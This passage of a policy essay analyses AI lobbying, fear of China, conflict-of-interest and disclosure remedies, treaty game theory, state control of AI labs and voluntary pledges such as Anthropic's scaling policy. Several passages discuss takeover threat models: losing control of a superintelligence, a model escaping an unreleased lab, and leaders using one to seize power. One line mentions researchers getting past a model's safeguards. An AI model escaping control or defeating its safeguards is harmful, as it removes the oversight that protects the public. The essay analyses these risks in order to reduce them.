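An outsider who sees only the weak requirement can't tell which row of the table applies. If he mistakes one of the first two rows for the other, his remedy has no effect. In the third row, each remedy works half as well as the right one does in the first two, and both are needed to reach 0.7.

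In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1999), Goldberg and Maggi tested the original model on American trade barriers from 1983 and found that it broadly fitted. To their surprise, the government seemed to give voters' welfare many times more weight than contributions. If AI policy were similar, λ would be small and fear of China would matter more. But their test concerned contributions and import barriers. AI companies also influence officials through information and a shared outlook, which cost much less than a campaign.

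The model so far treats influence and fear as separate, and they probably aren't. Companies lobby partly by telling officials that China is about to win. Suppose that *r* is 1 without any lobbying and that lobbying adds 4λ to it. With λ at 0.5, *r* is 3 and the requirement is 0.4, as in the third row. The remedies now have different effects:

- Halving λ also reduces *r* to 2, so the requirement rises to 0.65 instead of 0.55.
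- A treaty that halves the fear lobbying did not create reduces *r* only to 2.5, so the requirement rises to 0.45.
- An independent check that halves how much fear each unit of lobbying adds reduces *r* to 2, so the requirement rises to 0.5.

A remedy's value also depends on whether the government has already adopted another. The independent check adds 0.1 when it comes first, but only 0.05 after the government has halved λ, because less lobbying is left to check. The treaty is disappointing in this example because most of the fear comes from companies at home. It would do more if a rival posed a serious threat.

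Fear may in turn raise λ, because a frightened government needs its AI companies more and so may listen to them more. Companies can add to that fear even while asking for regulation. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States must stay decisively ahead of China. Making AI sound more dangerous strengthens the case for denying it to China, and gives China more reason to treat American laboratories as part of a military effort.

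### Remedies if companies steer policy

Conflict-of-interest rules are the most direct way to reduce companies' influence. They can require officials to sell their shares in AI companies and to wait before taking a job at one. Wei and colleagues report that ethics offices review AI conflicts less rigorously than conflicts in older industries, partly because the offices don't know the AI industry well. Wei and colleagues also cite Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for it in the European Union's AI Act. Companies also help pay for some positions inside government, which a rule about shareholdings would not cover.

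Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave the government without anyone who understands AI. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because nearly all credible people in the field have ties to industry or would want a job there later. Better public salaries would help, and a rule can remove a conflict without excluding the person, for example by requiring officials to sell their shares. But an official who believes that regulation helps China will still believe it after selling, and many interviewees thought governments could do little about outlooks that officials share with industry.

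The government could also hire more experts. Wei and colleagues suggest public investment in AI infrastructure and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, so that officials rely less on what companies tell them. But a company will always know more about its unreleased model than an agency does. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

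An agency can check a company's claims without knowing as much as the company does. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards without having built the model. A public laboratory could do the same if the law gave it access and its budget did not depend on the companies it tested. Private evaluators need the same independence. Wei and colleagues warn that AI auditors attend the same events as company staff and could come to share their views.

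Lobbying disclosure is a less demanding measure, and the interviewees expected less of it. Most doubted that transparency could curb industry influence by itself. One thought that making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly, and another described attending dinners where hosts read the limits on gifts as loosely as possible. A third was more hopeful and pointed to the federal laws on registering lobbyists and foreign agents, which this interviewee considered strict and effective.

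Disclosure would make it easier to find out who influenced a policy, though the pessimists are probably right that publishing a list of meetings won't prevent many meetings. It is hard to say whether technology leaders persuaded Trump to narrow his June 2026 order, because the public knows about their calls only from news reports. If the White House had to publish who called, when and what they asked for, Congress and voters could compare those requests with the final text.

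The last remedy in this group is to check companies' claims about rivals. Before officials reject a safety rule because of China, an independent body could publish an assessment of how far behind China is and how long the rule would delay domestic developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares today's AI lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. The body should also check companies that want regulation, since they make claims about China too.

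Such a body could itself easily exaggerate the threat, because intelligence agencies also gain money and attention when rivals look dangerous, and they can keep their evidence secret. This is a good reason to rely on public evidence where possible. The shrinking performance gap that Abiri cites against the case for racing comes from a published index, and outsiders can also estimate chip production and spending. An honest assessment might also conclude that China is closer than officials thought, which would raise *r*. The fear would then be justified, and the government should deal with the rivalry instead of blaming lobbyists.

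### Remedies if governments enlist companies

A verified agreement between states would reduce the fear directly. According to the Cairo Review, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international AI body, possibly including China, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 doesn't provide for inspections.

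*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two rival states need less trust in each other than many people think to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. According to the paper, racing could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give whoever controls the AI power over their own country. Each state would therefore rather hold back, as long as the other does too.

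The table shows the paper's payoffs, with the American payoff first. The paper's own table appears to list the two outcomes with unequal payoffs in the opposite order. That order would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did, so the table here follows the paper's written explanation instead.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
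| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

These payoffs also show how good the inspections have to be. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. If joint restraint were worth only 3 to each side, *p* would have to be above 50 percent. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would always be better, and inspections wouldn't help unless they also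 changed the payoffs. The hopeful conclusion therefore depends on how bad it would be to win the race, and the two sides of this debate disagree about that.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see enough to threaten the other country's security. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, since armies and businesses use the same systems. But they think a treaty on superintelligence could work, because building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence.

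Verification is the weakest part of the case for a treaty. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its operator is training a commercial chatbot or a superintelligence. Work on chatbots may also lead to superintelligence, since developers sell each generation of models while building the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A treaty could still limit the largest training runs for some years, and the safety research done in that time may be worth having even if the treaty eventually fails.

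The next remedy is legal protection for a company that refuses to allow an unsafe use. Congress could let an agency stop buying from such a company but forbid further punishment, such as cutting the company off from civilian agencies or its other customers. This remedy wouldn't change *s*, which in the model is what the government requires, but it would protect any additional restraint a company chooses. The split between the two courts that ruled on Anthropic's designations in 2026 shows the need for this protection.

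A company could abuse the protection by calling any use it disliked unsafe. Congress could guard against that by requiring test results or other technical evidence, and by protecting only companies that stated their limits before signing a contract. The government could still choose a supplier with no such limits, so soldiers would not have to depend on a company's permission. But the protection might fail when it mattered most, because a government with no other supplier would find it hard to accept a refusal. If frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the Cairo Review expects the state to demand guaranteed access and the right to override a company's limits.

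Congress could also limit emergency powers. Officials have used or threatened to use laws on defence production, exports and procurement against AI developers, often with little explanation. A law could require officials to give written reasons within a week, let a court review them quickly, and end each order after 60 days unless Congress renewed it.

But officials can also use these powers to stop a dangerous model, as they tried to do with Fable 5. A government that had to ask Congress first might act too late. Time limits avoid this problem because they let officials act at once and justify their actions afterwards. Congress could also set a higher standard for orders that remove a safeguard or force a company to supply a model than for orders that delay a release. A mistaken delay costs money, but officials can end it, whereas they may be unable to undo a mistaken release.

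### Would state control slow development down?

Some people hope the state will take over AI development because they fear an uncontrolled race between companies, while others want a takeover so that the United States can race faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. More recently, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review takes as a sign of contingency planning.

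Katzke and Futerman argue against the racing version. They accept two assumptions that the argument for racing needs, and try to show that these make racing a bad idea. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't claim to know whether superintelligence is near or how hard it would be to control.

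If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States would avoid this danger in only three cases. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close, and either side could lose it by slowing down for safety.

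Katzke and Futerman make this last point in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that a comfortable lead would let the United States give up some of it to improve safety. They argue that such a lead would itself give China a reason to attack.

If a superintelligence would give its makers a decisive advantage, losing control of it is also more likely and more harmful. The system would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other military and AI system, leaving its makers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they lost control, they would face a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, the few people directing it could overpower the rest of their own government and end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

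The paper has several weaknesses as an argument against state control. It may overstate the first danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, but that either might risk one if the other were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the first assumption is false, which would remove both the case for racing to superintelligence and Katzke and Futerman's reason for expecting both sides to prefer restraint.

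A government might also rank the outcomes differently from its citizens, because winning alone could be terrible for most people but attractive to the leaders who would hold the power. The payoffs would then be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame the race this way in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to his model could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The choice of game mostly reflects how much danger the modeller thinks the players see, so none of these models can establish that governments see it.

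In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. If an agreement reduced the 20 percent to 5 percent, it would hold back. But if it thought the chance of losing control was 1 percent, it would build even with the agreement.

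The paper's argument also has little relevance to officials who don't expect superintelligence. Several people who shaped Trump's AI policy wanted American companies to win world markets, an aim Katzke and Futerman distinguish from the race they criticise.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project would speed up AI development, because the project's purpose would be to build AI far smarter than human experts before anyone else. But it adds that a later halt might be easier to arrange, with fewer developers to coordinate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* predicts that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers. It leaves open whether the United States would speed up overall, because pooling everyone's chips would speed up development while other effects of centralising would slow it down. It also discusses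 how much China would speed up in response and the risk of concentrated power.

China's reaction to a national project could cancel out the project's benefit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), other states might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless central project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

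The model can illustrate the problem. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and *r* is 3, which makes the requirement 0.4, and that lobbying has no effect on fear. If a takeover removes the companies' influence completely, the requirement rises to 0.7. But if the takeover also alarms China, and China's response doubles *r* to 6, the requirement falls back to 0.4, and the country has the same safety rules as before despite the upheaval of a takeover.

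State control seems likely to slow public releases but speed up development. In June 2026 American officials delayed two models but did not ask either developer to stop training. A government that fears China has good reason to keep a powerful model from the public while using it and building its successor. Withholding the model would reduce misuse by criminals but do little to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape from a laboratory that has never released it. Owning shares in developers would not change these incentives unless the government also had a reason to want restraint.

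Slower American releases could also send customers elsewhere. The Cairo Review argues that open models, particularly Chinese ones, will become more attractive the more freely Washington intervenes. Officials who intervened to stay ahead of China could therefore help Chinese developers.

### What voluntary pledges can bear

If neither companies nor governments can be relied on to support strict rules, a company might still promise to restrain itself. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building.

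Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, a change Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a comprehensive rewrite, effective 24 February, that relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

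There is a reasonable case for the change, because if Anthropic stopped alone while less careful developers continued, it would lose its influence on the industry and the world might be no safer. But that was just as true in 2023, so either Anthropic had not thought the pledge through or it became harder to keep as competition grew. Either way, a legislator who had decided that the pledge made a law unnecessary would have been wrong. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had worried that such company policies would set the agenda for regulation.

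A pause that depends on having a lead can't last long. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and counts anything over three months as a significant lead. If it pauses while its competitors continue at the same speed, it can start again after three months, because its lead is no longer significant. If two developers are level, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are, even though a close race is when both are most tempted to neglect safety.

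Anthropic's new policy dropped its broad promise to pause. On the day the policy took effect, Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline over military uses of Claude, but the company kept its two narrow bans on such uses despite the consequences. The timing doesn't show that the Pentagon caused the policy change, and the reported reason was competition. Anthropic likely dropped the promise and kept the bans because it could refuse two uses and still keep up with its competitors, but would fall behind if it stopped developing new models.

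Company pledges seem able to support limits on particular uses, publication of test results, and short delays such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. They are much less reliable for a long pause that only one company observes. The law offers little help, because a company that openly changes its policy before breaking the old one has probably not deceived anyone.

A conditional pledge, in which one side promises to cooperate if the other does, might hold up better. Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of commitment but doubt that any promise between states could be strong enough when survival is at stake. Companies have less to lose. Each developer could promise to pause at a stated level of danger if all the others did, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. No company would have to fall behind to keep its promise. The companies would need protection from antitrust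 law, which only the government can give, and a developer that refused to join could prevent the pause from starting.
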